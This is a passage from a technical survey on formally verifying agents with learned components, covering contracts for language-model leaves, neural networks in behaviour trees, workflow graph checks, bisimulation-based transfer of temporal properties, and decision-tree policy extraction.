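The provider might not let anyone inspect the model or reproduce its answers exactly. The verifier can still replace this leaf with a contract, a statement of which outputs are possible in which situations. Here the contract is that the leaf always results in either charging or moving. The verifier leaves that choice open and computes the worst case.

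The result is the same MDP as for the agent program with two applicable plans, and its success probability is at least 0.972. This lower bound holds for every language model whose answers satisfy the contract, regardless of the prompt and of whether the answers are sampled or depend on earlier deliveries. Computing it requires no queries to the model. If the requirement were 0.97, this bound would complete the proof.

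As with predicate abstraction, the model contains every run of the real system and possibly some others, so a rule that holds for all the model's runs also holds for the real system. This reasoning fails for claims that something remains *possible*. nuXmv confirmed that the drone in the model, which may fly in any direction at every tick, can always still reach its goal, but a network that chooses the direction may never choose the moves that lead there.

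A contract must also cover the ways a part can fail to answer. If the language model times out and its leaf returns failure, the tick goes on to "Move", which the contract already allows. If the leaf instead returned running while it waited, the robot could stand at base forever, and the lower bound would be zero.

### Networks inside behaviour trees

Some components are small enough that the verifier needs no contract for them. A neuro-symbolic behaviour tree has leaves that call a neural network, and BehaVerify can replace such a network with an exact table. It runs the network on every combination of inputs, which must be integers within fixed limits, and copies the outputs into the nuXmv model.

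Serbinowska and colleagues tested this on a drone that flies to one goal after another on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the drone's position and the goal as four numbers, which gives 10,000 rows. It has one layer of 1,000 ReLU units and selects one of four directions or no move. The researchers trained two such networks. One was correct on all its training data and the other on 99.95 percent of it.

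nuXmv took about a second to prove for each network that the drone never enters an obstacle. It took 9 seconds to prove that the drone with the first network always reaches its goal, provided the goal is not itself an obstacle. This was false for the second network, and after 33 seconds nuXmv returned a run in which the drone stops short of its goal and stays there. A few wrong answers in 10,000 were enough to cause this, because when the drone stays where it is, the network receives the same input and gives the same answer again.

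The table's size depends on the inputs rather than on the network, so a much larger network would take little more computation. But ten sensor readings with 100 possible values each would require 10²⁰ rows. BehaVerify can also write the network's arithmetic into the model, although the experiments did not use this option.

When the table is too large, a contract can replace it, but it must restrict the network's choices enough to prove the property. In the drone example, if the contract allows any of the network's five actions, the drone can fly into an obstacle and nothing useful can be proved. If the contract is that the network never chooses a direction leading into an obstacle, the first property follows. The step-wise tools for neural networks can check this contract separately because it concerns one decision at a time. The contract does not prove the second property, because a drone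 that never moves also satisfies it.

Serbinowska and colleagues argue that reaching the goal cannot simply be expressed as a question about the network alone. A stricter condition, that every action must shorten the remaining route around the obstacles, can be expressed this way. A drone 12 steps from its goal then arrives in 12 ticks. However, this contract rejects a network that takes a harmless detour, although the exact table would accept it.

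### Learned modules inside BDI agents

Designers of BDI agents have put machine learning into almost every part of the reasoning cycle, though very unevenly. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviewed 98 papers, some covering several parts. It found 62 on planning and 46 on representing beliefs, but only seven on belief revision, which resolves conflicts between new information and existing beliefs, and three on deciding which goals to pursue. None used learning to generate the options from which an agent chooses its goals. About half of the papers relied on language models. The review interprets BDI broadly and includes many language-model agents whose designers never used the term.

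Agiollo and Omicini suggest that verification partly explains this pattern. Belief revision and the choice of goals ideally need formal checks on their results, but most learned models allow little formal checking. They also describe the verification of symbolic plans as underdeveloped, even though planning is by far the most popular use.

How much a contract can achieve depends on which part of the agent is learned. The easiest case is plan selection, because the interpreter can ensure that a learned selector picks only applicable plans, whatever it has learned. Verifying the program with the choice of plan left open, as Archibald and colleagues do for CAN, therefore covers every possible selector. Early work on learned plan selection used decision trees to estimate which plan was most likely to succeed.

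A learned sensing module instead adds beliefs. Its contract might require the agent to always have exactly one belief about its battery, with a value from 0 to 3. AJPF could then check what the program decides for every value at every step. However, this cannot show that the robot arrives, because the contract allows the agent to believe forever that a full battery is empty. A useful contract also has to limit how far a belief can be from the truth.

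Plan generation is the most common use of learning in these agents and the hardest case, because the surrounding structure guarantees least there. Of the 62 papers on planning, 51 have a learned model write new plans, and only a few of these use a rigorous symbolic format. When a model writes the plan, the program text no longer limits what the agent can do, so the contract permits any sequence of available actions unless something else checks each plan before it runs.

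One design avoids this by limiting what the learned part can decide. Agiollo and Omicini describe an agent, written for the Jason interpreter, that receives a decision tree's suggestions as beliefs and decides whether to follow each one or rely on rules written by experts. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a similar division for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes all the executive decisions, such as where to go next, and machine learning handles narrower tasks such as classifying images. This is so far only a proposal, without experiments.

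### Workflows built around language models

Many developers now arrange language-model calls in a workflow graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which steps may come next. A router node selects one of several edges, often based on a model's output.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that checks such graphs before anyone runs them. It reads workflows from four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. These represent workflows in different ways. LangGraph stores an explicit graph, for example, while Google ADK nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops. Agentproof translates all of them into one type of graph with labelled nodes and edges, much as the AIL gives several agent languages a common base. It then runs six structural checks:

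- Every exit is reachable from the entry.
- Every reachable node has some path to an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge that leaves a router has a condition.
- The workflow contains a human approval step, if the user requires one.
- Every tool node states which tools it uses.

When a check fails, the tool usually returns a path that shows the problem. In one email-sorting workflow, a developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but did not connect it to the step that sends them. Agentproof reports the path from the start to the draft, where the workflow stops. A tester would find the missing connection only by trying an ordinary message.

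Users can also write temporal rules in seven fixed forms. Agentproof turns each rule into a small automaton and explores all pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, so that it covers every path through the graph. The rule

```
tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review
```

requires a review after each draft. By the paper's definition, the automaton starts waiting when a draft appears and reports a violation only if a second draft appears before the review. A workflow that drafts once, sends the email without a review and ends would therefore pass.

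One of the 15 example rules requires an approval *after* a deployment, which does not stop anyone from deploying first. An optional version of the human approval check is better suited to verifying that approval comes first. It removes all the approval steps from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If it is, some path reaches that tool without approval.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows with an average of about eight nodes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had no way to reach its exit, one had unconditional edges at a router and one had a tool node without any tools. Ten lacked a human approval step, though the researchers acknowledge that some may not have needed one. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the results show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common such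 defects are. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

A result also depends on correct extraction. On 27 test cases, Agentproof found exactly the right nodes and edges, but these were simplified programs rather than real applications. For LangGraph, it recognises human steps by looking for the word "human" in a node's name. A human step with another name causes a false alarm. A model call with "human" in its name would be a worse problem, because Agentproof could accept it as an approval.

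Agentproof does not check what the models write. Xavier and colleagues leave the truth and harmfulness of outputs to run-time filters. In effect, the tool gives every model the widest contract the graph permits, so the workflow may take any edge at a router. A temporal rule that holds on all paths therefore holds for any model. Some reported violations may lie on paths that no model would take, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

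By contrast, the check for paths to an exit only establishes that the workflow *can* end. Suppose the delivery robot runs a workflow in which a model repeatedly reads the battery level and chooses between charging and moving, and the workflow exits once the robot arrives. The check succeeds because every node has a path to the exit, but a model that always chooses to charge would stay in the loop forever.

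### When a contract is too weak

A contract loose enough to be certainly true may be too weak to prove anything useful. For the delivery robot, the verifier can calculate exactly how strong the contract must be. The table assumes that the robot starts with a full battery and that the opaque part makes every decision at base, within the stated limits.

| Contract at base | Lowest possible success probability |
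|---|---|
| Any available action | 0 |
| Moves with three units | 0.972 |
| Moves with three units, charges with one | 0.982 |
| Moves with three units, charges with one or two | 0.99 |

The first contract allows the robot to charge forever. The third is enough to prove the requirement of 0.98 and doesn't specify what happens with two units, so a verifier doesn't need to predict the model's choice in that case.

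There are two ways to make sure that the third contract holds. One is to check the opaque part separately, for example with a solver if it is a neural network. The other is to enforce the contract through the structure. In a behaviour tree, the designer can put a branch that charges with one unit before the branch that consults the language model:

```
Selector
    Sequence
        At base?
        Only one unit left?
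        Charge
    Sequence
        At base?
        Battery below full?
        Consult language model
    Move
```

The tick now reaches the model only when the robot is at base with two units. Iovino and colleagues mention earlier work that similarly added a learned subtree that might perform unreliably to a behaviour tree, while preserving some guarantees for the whole tree.

Enforcement can also block most unsafe actions and still leave an agent unable to complete most of its tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a filter blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.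 This is only one study, but it suggests that a contract should cover task completion as well as forbidden actions. Writing a contract is also error-prone. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning.

Another response is to use records of the opaque part's behaviour to estimate what it usually does. Iovino and colleagues describe methods that estimate how often each leaf of a behaviour tree succeeds, and others that infer a tree's transition probabilities from noisy observations. The verifier replaces the open choice with these estimates and obtains a Markov chain.

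Take the first tree with a language model, without the extra branch. Suppose the operator's records contain 100 decisions at base with a low battery, and the model charged in 40 of them. If it charges with probability 0.4 whenever the battery is low, the robot succeeds with probability 0.981 and meets the requirement. But 40 out of 100 is also compatible with a true probability of 0.31, and the robot meets the requirement only if this probability is at least about 0.34. If the model had charged in 400 out of 1,000 decisions, the uncertainty would be small enough to conclude that the robot meets the requirement. Low batteries at base are rare, however, so collecting even 100 decisions takes roughly 900 deliveries.

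Even with more records, the operator has to assume that the model behaves the same way each time. The model might charge less often with one unit than with two, or behave differently after a long series of failures. It might also change when the provider updates it, and the operator would then have to collect new records. The guarantee of 0.982 for the tree with the extra branch would still hold after such an update, because it does not depend on how often the model charges.

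## When a temporal property carries over from one mechanism to another

A contract covers every component that satisfies it, but operators often have a proof for only one mechanism and want to know whether it will still apply if they replace that mechanism with another. This depends on how closely the two induced models match and on the logic used to express the property.

The comparison assumes that both mechanisms run in the same environment model and that both induced models use the same labels. A temporal formula can refer only to labels. The trace of a run is the sequence of label sets along it. With the labels "site" and "failed", the trace of a delivery in which both moves succeed is two empty sets followed by {"site"} forever.

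In *Abstraction*, a pair of lectures on model checking, Katoen (2010) distinguishes strong preservation, under which both positive and negative results carry over, from weak preservation, under which only positive results do.

### Equal sets of traces

Two induced models with the same set of traces satisfy the same LTL formulas, because whether a run satisfies an LTL formula depends only on the run's labels. If one model has only some of the other's traces, it satisfies every LTL formula that the other satisfies.

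Two mechanisms with the same set of traces can still satisfy a property with different probabilities. For example, suppose that whenever the delivery robot is at base with one or two units, one policy charges with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.3. Every run that is possible under one is possible under the other, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. But the first succeeds with probability 0.981 and the second with probability 0.979, so only the first meets the requirement of 0.98.

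### Choosing a route early or late

Two agents can also have the same traces but make a decision at different times. Suppose a robot drives from its base to a junction and then takes the left or right route. An early agent adopts a plan for one of the routes at the base and keeps to it, while a late agent chooses at the junction.

```
early:  base -> junction (left plan)  -> left
        base -> junction (right plan) -> right

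late:   base -> junction -> left
                junction -> right
```

The labels are "junction", "left" and "right", so the plan is invisible. Both agents have the same two traces. Yet the CTL formula

AG (junction → (EF left ∧ EF right))

holds only for the late agent. It reads: whenever the robot is at the junction, it is still possible to go left and still possible to go right. The early agent arrives with a plan that has already ruled out one of the routes.

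Bisimulation is a stricter relation that detects this difference. It pairs states of the two models so that paired states have the same labels, and every step from either state has a matching step from the other such that the resulting states are also paired. Two models are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their initial states. The route agents are not bisimilar because the late agent's junction state cannot be paired with either of the early agent's plan states. The "left plan" state has no match for the late agent's step to the right, and the "right plan" state has no match for its step to the left.

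Bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas of CTL\*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL and lets their operators combine freely. For every run of one model, we can build a matching run of the other, one step at a time. The two runs have the same trace and pass through paired states at every step, so any claim about what is possible from an intermediate state is true in both models or false in both. Conversely, if every state has finitely many successors, models that agree on all CTL formulas are bisimilar.

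An infinite model can be bisimilar to a small finite one. Katoen's example is Lamport's bakery algorithm, in which two processes draw ever higher ticket numbers to decide whose turn it is. The algorithm's behavior depends only on whether each number is zero and which of the two is larger, so the infinite system is bisimilar to one with nine states. The same is true of the language-model agent that keeps a complete log and always chooses as the recharge rule does. Pairing each combination of world state and log with the world state alone gives a bisimulation between the agent's infinite model and the recharge rule's small one.

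Equal traces are sometimes enough. Katoen (2019) notes in *Bisimulation Quotienting* that trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide if no state has two successors with the same labels and no two initial states share their labels. If the labels give the exact position and battery level, the delivery robot meets this condition under any memoryless policy. The committed program also meets it, because its next intention follows from its current one and the new observation. The early route agent does not, because its two junction states differ only in the hidden plan.

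### From a permissive model to a restricted one

Model B simulates model A if B can match every step of A, even if B has steps that A cannot match. The late agent simulates the early agent, but not vice versa.

If a permissive model simulates a more restricted one, any universal property of the permissive model also holds in the restricted one. A universal property concerns all continuations, so it cannot state that some run exists, and it can negate only basic propositions. It carries over because every run of the restricted model has a match in the permissive model. The result also covers LTL, since universal CTL\* includes an equivalent of every LTL formula, provided that every state in both models has a successor. The delivery robot's `end` command ensures that every state does.

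Universal properties can still depend on when an agent decides. The formula

AG (junction → (AF left ∨ AF right))

reads: whenever the robot is at the junction, it is certain to go left or certain to go right. This holds for the early agent but not for the late one, even though their traces are the same. Simulation guarantees transfer only from the late agent to the early one.

Preservation is weak here, so a property that fails in the permissive model may still hold in the restricted one. In the agent program with two applicable plans, the robot can end up at base with one unit, but this never happens if the interpreter always takes the charging plan. Claims that something is possible do not carry over either. Both limits also apply to contracts, because the model with a contract simulates every model in which the component satisfies the contract.

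### Matching probabilities

Now suppose that both route agents choose with even odds. Measured from the base, the chance of going left is 0.5 for each. At the junction, it is still 0.5 for the late agent, but for the early agent it is either 1 or 0, depending on its plan. The PCTL formula

P≥1 [ G (junction → P≥0.5 [ F left ]) ]

therefore holds only for the late agent. (G stands for "always" and F for "eventually".) The outer operator measures probability from the base, and the inner one measures it again from the junction. The delivery robot's requirement has a single probability operator at the front. Two models agree on it whenever they assign the same probabilities to sets of traces, even if they are not bisimilar. Formulas with an inner probability operator need a closer match.

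*Probabilistic Bisimulation* (Katoen, 2011) defines when two Markov chains match by grouping their states into classes. States in the same class must have the same labels and the same total probability of moving into each class in one step. The two chains are bisimilar if they also start in each class with the same probability. Bisimilar chains satisfy the same PCTL formulas, because equal one-step probabilities between classes give equal probabilities for longer sequences of classes, and these determine whether each formula holds.

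The converse holds as well, so a single PCTL formula with different answers proves that two chains are not bisimilar. Katoen shows that there is always such a formula built only from propositions, conjunctions and upper limits on next-step probabilities. For the route agents, we can use

P≤0 [ X P≤0 [ X left ] ]

where X means "in the next step". It reads: there is no chance that the next step leads to a state from which the robot has no chance of going left in the step after that. This is true at the late agent's base. It is false at the early agent's, because the right plan leads to such a state with probability 0.5.

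Bisimulation also preserves PCTL for MDPs, but there it can be stricter than necessary. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that we can restate with plans. Suppose one agent has plans A and B for reaching one of three sites, and another agent has plans A, B and C.

| Plan | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
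| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For every set of sites, plan C's probability of reaching it is within the range that A and B span. The highest and lowest probabilities are therefore the same for both agents, and no PCTL formula distinguishes them. But no random mixture of A and B produces the same probabilities as C, so the agents are not bisimilar. Song and colleagues define weaker relations that match PCTL exactly. Two MDPs that are not bisimilar under ordinary probabilistic bisimulation may still satisfy the same PCTL properties.

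### Identical induced Markov chains

The simplest bisimilar models are identical ones. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for identical models among the chains induced by neural networks. They used Storm to compute an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. They then trained 100 networks to imitate this policy, each with a different random seed, and used COOL-MC to build each network's induced chain.

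Of the 100 networks, 82 had the same chain and completed the five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 formed nine groups, and none of them completed the jobs with probability 1. A PCTL result for one of the 82 networks applies to the other 81 without another check, as long as it concerns only the part of the environment that the chain covers.

The 82 networks still differed internally. The second most important input was the fuel level for some and the taxi's horizontal position for others. The agreement also ended when the researchers changed the environment to require more jobs. The table gives the probability that each of five networks from this group completes all its jobs.

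| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

None of the five networks could complete nine jobs. The longer tasks take the taxi into states that the five-job chain does not cover, so the networks' agreement on that chain does not show how they behave in those states.

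Gross and colleagues also built a permissive policy that allows any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. Its induced model simulates each network's chain. Verification with Storm showed that some way of choosing among the allowed actions completes ten jobs with probability 1. This result only establishes that such a way exists, so it does not carry over to the individual networks or to a majority vote among them. The majority vote always completed seven jobs but never eight.

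### Steps of different sizes

Bisimulation matches single steps, but a policy and an agent program may divide the same behaviour into different numbers of steps. Suppose the delivery robot is at base with two units of battery. Under the recharge rule, a policy charges and the battery is full in the next state. An agent program that makes the same choice may register an event, select a plan and adopt it as an intention before it charges. If each of these counts as a step, the program's model passes through three extra states with the same position and battery level.

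Let "low" label the states at base with less than a full battery, and "full" those with three units. The formula

AG (low → AX full)

reads: whenever the battery is low at base, it is full in the very next step. (AX stands for "on all paths, in the next step".) This holds for the policy and fails for the program. With AF, "on all paths, eventually", in place of AX, it holds for both. Limits on the number of steps cause the same problem. The policy delivers within three steps with probability 0.891, but a program that needs four steps per action cannot deliver within three.

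A verifier can avoid the problem by letting one step of the model run the interpreter until its next external action. Otherwise, it needs a weaker relation. A stutter step leaves the labels unchanged, and two traces are stutter equivalent if they are the same once we remove immediate repetitions. The second lecture of Katoen's *Abstraction* shows that stutter-equivalent traces satisfy the same LTL formulas without "next". According to *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, Leslie Lamport's criticism of "next" led researchers to study logics without it. Many properties of agent programs do not need "next". *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) lists "eventually" and "always" as operators in AJPF's property language, and both are insensitive to stuttering.

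Stutter bisimulation is the corresponding relation for branching properties. It lets a single step match a sequence of steps, as long as the robot's situation stays equivalent until the last step. The policy's charging step can therefore match the program's four steps.

However, stutter bisimulation by itself does not preserve "eventually". Suppose that after selecting the charging plan, the program can either carry it out or go back and select a plan again. It can still charge from every state in this loop, so each of these states is stutter bisimilar to the policy's state at base with two units. But the program has a run in which it keeps selecting plans forever and never charges, so "the battery will eventually be full" is true for the policy and false for the program.

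Such endless stuttering is called divergence. Katoen's remedy is to pair two states only if both can stutter forever or neither can. With this condition, the relation preserves all of CTL\* except "next", for finite models in which every state has a successor. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) proves that in deterministic systems any stutter bisimulation meets the condition automatically. A deterministic program that deliberates forever never charges, so it would not match the policy even without the condition. The problem can arise when a program may either act or continue deliberating.

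Probabilities can make that case harmless. If the program deliberates for another round with probability 0.5 each time, it continues forever with probability 0. "Eventually full" then has probability 1, even though the LTL formula still fails because an endless run exists. Baier, Katoen and colleagues (2005) study strong and weak bisimulations for Markov chains in *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains*. For models with open choices, Song and colleagues define weak bisimulations that preserve PCTL without "next" or step limits.

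Two agent programs that satisfy the same temporal properties when run alone can behave differently alongside another agent. For example, a program that has crashed and one that deliberates forever both leave the world unchanged. *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (2020) explains that the usual translation adds a loop to every state without a successor, after which CTL\* without "next" cannot distinguish the two programs. But unless the model enforces fair turns, the deliberating program can take every turn and prevent a second agent from ever moving, which a crashed program cannot do. *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (2009) proves that a stricter relation, which separates crashed states from looping ones, preserves these properties whatever other system runs alongside.

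The table lists the five relations with a typical pair of mechanisms for each.

| Relation between induced models | Properties that carry over | Typical pair of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sets of traces | LTL | Agents that choose between the same routes at different times |
| Simulation | Universal CTL\*, from the permissive model to the restricted one | An agent program with an open choice of plan, and the same program with a fixed selection rule |
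| Bisimulation | CTL\* | A policy table and a behaviour tree that choose the same actions |
| Stutter bisimulation that respects divergence | CTL\* without "next" | A policy and an agent program that reasons for several steps before each action |
| Probabilistic bisimulation | PCTL | A policy table and a neural network with the same induced Markov chain |

### Mismatched labels and merged states

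Any of these relations can hold even when a label means different things in the two models. Suppose the corridor on the robot's right at the junction is closed. One team writes a policy that always turns left, names the corridors from the robot's point of view, and proves that the robot never enters "right". Another team writes an agent program that always takes the corridor on the left of the floor plan, and names the corridors as the plan shows them. The robot drives down the plan from top to bottom, so the corridor on the plan's left is the closed one on the robot's right.

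In both induced models, the robot goes from the base to "junction" and then to "left", so the proof that it never enters "right" holds for both. But the agent program labels the closed corridor "left", and it drives the robot into that corridor every time. Taking the labels from a single environment model prevents this mismatch, because each corridor then has the same name under every mechanism.

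A comparison also covers only the labels it includes. *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability* (2015), for example, defines probabilistic bisimulation relative to a chosen set of propositions. If a verifier compares two mechanisms using only "site" and "failed", a property about charging does not carry over.

States can also lose information while a tool builds the model. Volk and colleagues describe a Python interface for Storm that uses an equality test to decide whether it has already explored a state. The user must ensure that this test compares everything relevant, which for the committed program includes the intention.

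Suppose the test compares only position and battery level, and a new request arrives while the robot is at base with two units of battery. The program charges, adopts the intention to keep moving and sets off. If the first move fails, the robot is again at base with two units, but it will now try to move. The tool treats this as the same state as the initial one, in which the robot charges. It therefore computes a success probability of 0.99 instead of 0.972, so a program that violates the requirement passes.

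### Establishing the relation

For programs in a formally defined language, a proof about the translator can cover every program at once. Zhao and Sanan (2023), in *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Reactive Systems*, give such a proof for a translation from BPEL, a language for business processes, to their specification language PiCore. The two languages define states in the same way, so the proof can pair each state with an equal one. It then shows that each execution step in one language has a counterpart in the other. The proofs for CAN and vGOAL discussed earlier also match the steps of two systems. Such proofs take a lot of work, and any change to the semantics requires further proof.

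Once the proof exists, each new program needs only an automatic translation. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* generates PRISM models directly from agent programs. It also lets an agent check its model while running, to predict future events and choose a strategy. The model checker is then part of the decision mechanism, so an earlier result for the program alone may no longer apply.

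Trained networks and language models have no such language semantics, so the verifier has to compare each pair of mechanisms separately. This is simple if both are deterministic and memoryless. The verifier builds the induced chain for one and queries the other in every state where the robot has to act. If they always choose the same action, the chains are identical.

The partition refinement algorithm can test mechanisms with memory for bisimulation. It pools the states of both models and groups them by label. It then splits any group where only some states can step into a given group, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the route example, the three junction states start in one group. Only two of them can step to "left", and a different pair can step to "right", so the algorithm separates all three. The two base states then lead to different groups and separate as well, so the agents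 are not bisimilar.

For a model with *N* states and *M* transitions, Katoen gives a running time proportional to *M* log *N* for checking bisimulation, and roughly *MN* for checking simulation or the divergence-respecting stutter relation. With a million states and ten million transitions, bisimulation takes about 200 million basic operations and the other two take about ten trillion, ignoring constant factors. Deciding whether two models have the same traces is PSPACE-complete, and known algorithms can take exponential time. Bisimilar models always have equal traces, so it makes sense to try bisimulation first even when only LTL properties matter.

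Grouping equivalent states can also speed up model checking. In one of Katoen's examples, a wireless communication protocol, grouping reduced a Markov chain from 804,837 states to 35,961 and cut the total time to about an eighth.

Comparing two mechanisms in this way requires both induced models. Once the verifier has built the new mechanism's model, checking a single requirement on it directly is usually simpler than comparing it with the old one. A comparison is more useful when there are many properties to check, or when people may add more later. However, a network can fail the comparison if it differs from the original policy in just one reachable state, even if the robot almost never enters that state.

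## Copying a decision mechanism by learning

When a network is too large or complicated for a verification tool, an engineer can train a simpler mechanism, often a decision tree, to make the same choices, and then verify the simpler one. This is useful because, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks. A decision tree is easier to analyse because each path from its root to a leaf is a list of simple comparisons, such as "battery below 3", and each leaf usually contains a single action.

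The proof then holds for the copy. Whether we can also conclude anything about the original depends on the states where the two make different choices and on how likely the original is to reach those states.

### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER. Its teacher is a trained neural policy with a Q-function, which estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes a given action and then does what the teacher would do. VIPER repeats four steps:

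1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it visits. In the first round this policy is the teacher, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Look up the teacher's action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to the cost of the worst action there.
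4. Train a decision tree on this set with a standard algorithm.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

VIPER runs the tree because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the teacher never visits. Suppose the first tree copies the delivery robot's recharge rule badly and moves from base with two units. If that move fails, the robot is at base with one unit. The recharge rule never reaches that state, so its own runs contain no example of what to do there, but running the tree can supply one.

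The weighting makes the tree more accurate where mistakes do more harm. For the delivery robot, we can use the probability of success as the value. At base with two units, charging gives 0.99. Moving once and then following the recharge rule gives 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.909, so this mistake lowers the probability of success by 0.081. Moving with one unit always fails, which lowers it by 0.99. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, treats all mistakes alike. In the Atari game Pong, it needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to match the teacher's perfect score, while VIPER needed 769. Even VIPER's trees do not offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

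### Proofs about the extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues also built a simplified Pong in which a paddle must keep a single ball in play. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in simulation. To prove that the tree never loses, they used the solver Z3 to check that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps. The same argument applies from the new position, so the ball stays in play forever.

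Z3 found a counterexample. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region fixes this, as does making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know whether it had others. The proof about the repaired tree doesn't settle that either.

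A copy can also inherit its teacher's faults. In the cart-pole task, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. A network and the tree copied from it both had perfect scores, but neither had the property to be proved, that the pole returns to the upright position. The score only required the pole not to fall too far. The property was then proved for a tree copied from a control-theory teacher, in a small region around the upright position and with an approximation of the physics.

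### High agreement with a failed requirement

Suppose a copy of the recharge rule always moves. The table shows how often the recharge rule makes each decision in an average delivery that starts with a full battery.

| Situation | Decisions per delivery | Recharge rule | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, three units | 1.11 | move | move |
| Base, two units | 0.11 | charge | move |
| Halfway, two units | 1.00 | move | move |
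| Halfway, one unit | 0.10 | move | move |

The copy and the original differ in 0.11 of 2.32 decisions, so they agree 95.2 percent of the time. But this copy is the always-go rule, which succeeds with probability 0.972 instead of 0.99 and fails the requirement.

Another copy follows the recharge rule, except that when the robot is at base with a full battery, it tosses a coin and charges needlessly half the time. It agrees with the original on only 76 percent of decisions but still succeeds with probability 0.99, because a needless charge only takes time. Anyone who chose between these two copies by how often they agree with the original would pick the wrong one. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which one policy differs from the teacher in a single state and earns no reward, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the maximum.

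The costs that VIPER uses as weights are a better guide. Bastani and colleagues prove that the total loss in value equals the sum of the costs of the copy's actions, weighted by how often the copy takes them. The always-go copy moves from base with two units 0.1 times per delivery on average, and with one unit 0.01 times. The loss is therefore

0.1 × 0.081 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.018

which is exactly the difference between 0.99 and 0.972. This calculation requires the true costs, however, and a trained network only has estimates of them. It also covers only the one goal that the reward measures.

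### A bound for every property of runs

A cruder bound needs no costs and covers every property of runs. Assume that the original and the copy are both deterministic, and imagine running them side by side with the same luck, so that the same action in the same state always has the same outcome for both. The two runs are then identical until they reach a state where the mechanisms choose different actions. Let *d* be the probability that the original ever reaches such a state. One run can satisfy a property φ while the other violates it only if the runs separate, so

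|P(φ, original) − P(φ, copy)| ≤ d

The recharge rule reaches base with two units only if its first move fails, so *d* is 0.1 for the always-go copy. The bound guarantees a success probability of at least 0.89, which is too weak to decide whether the copy meets the requirement. The success probability actually changes by only 0.018, because most of the runs in which the copy decides differently still succeed. For another property, "the robot recharges at some point", the probability drops from 0.1 to 0, so no smaller bound would be valid for all properties.

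An agreement rate gives a useful bound on *d* only when runs are short, because *d* is at most the average number of differing decisions per run. With 99.9 percent agreement and ten decisions per run, *d* is at most 0.01. With 1,000 decisions per run, the bound rises to 1 and is useless.

The copy also needs access to whatever the original stores in memory. For example, a tree that copies the committed program needs the current intention as an input.

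### Exact and nearly exact trees

If the original is a table, a tree can copy it without any errors. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, present a tool that does this for controllers that other software has computed. If all states in the table have the same action, the tool creates a leaf with that action. Otherwise, it picks the comparison that best separates the actions, splits the table in two and repeats the process for each part. Tree learning normally tolerates some errors so that the tree generalises to new cases. This tool continues until every leaf is correct, so *d* is zero and every proof about the table's runs also holds for the tree. For the recharge rule, the result could be:

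```
at base?
    yes: battery below 3?
        yes: charge
        no:  move
    no:  move
```

An exact tree is useful mainly because people can read it and small devices can store it. It does little to make verification possible, since someone must first compute the whole table, usually with a tool that already guarantees the result. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a cruise controller that must keep its car from ever hitting the one in front. The controller's table takes up 418 MB, while a standard exact tree has 987 nodes. Using comparisons based on the equations of motion reduced the tree to 11 nodes, and the researchers could understand it well enough to find a bug in the original model.

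Many computed controllers permit several actions in a state, and a tree can be much smaller if it keeps only one of them. The cruise controller's tree then needs just three nodes, but it always slows the car to its minimum speed. This is still safe, although it no longer keeps the car close to the one in front.

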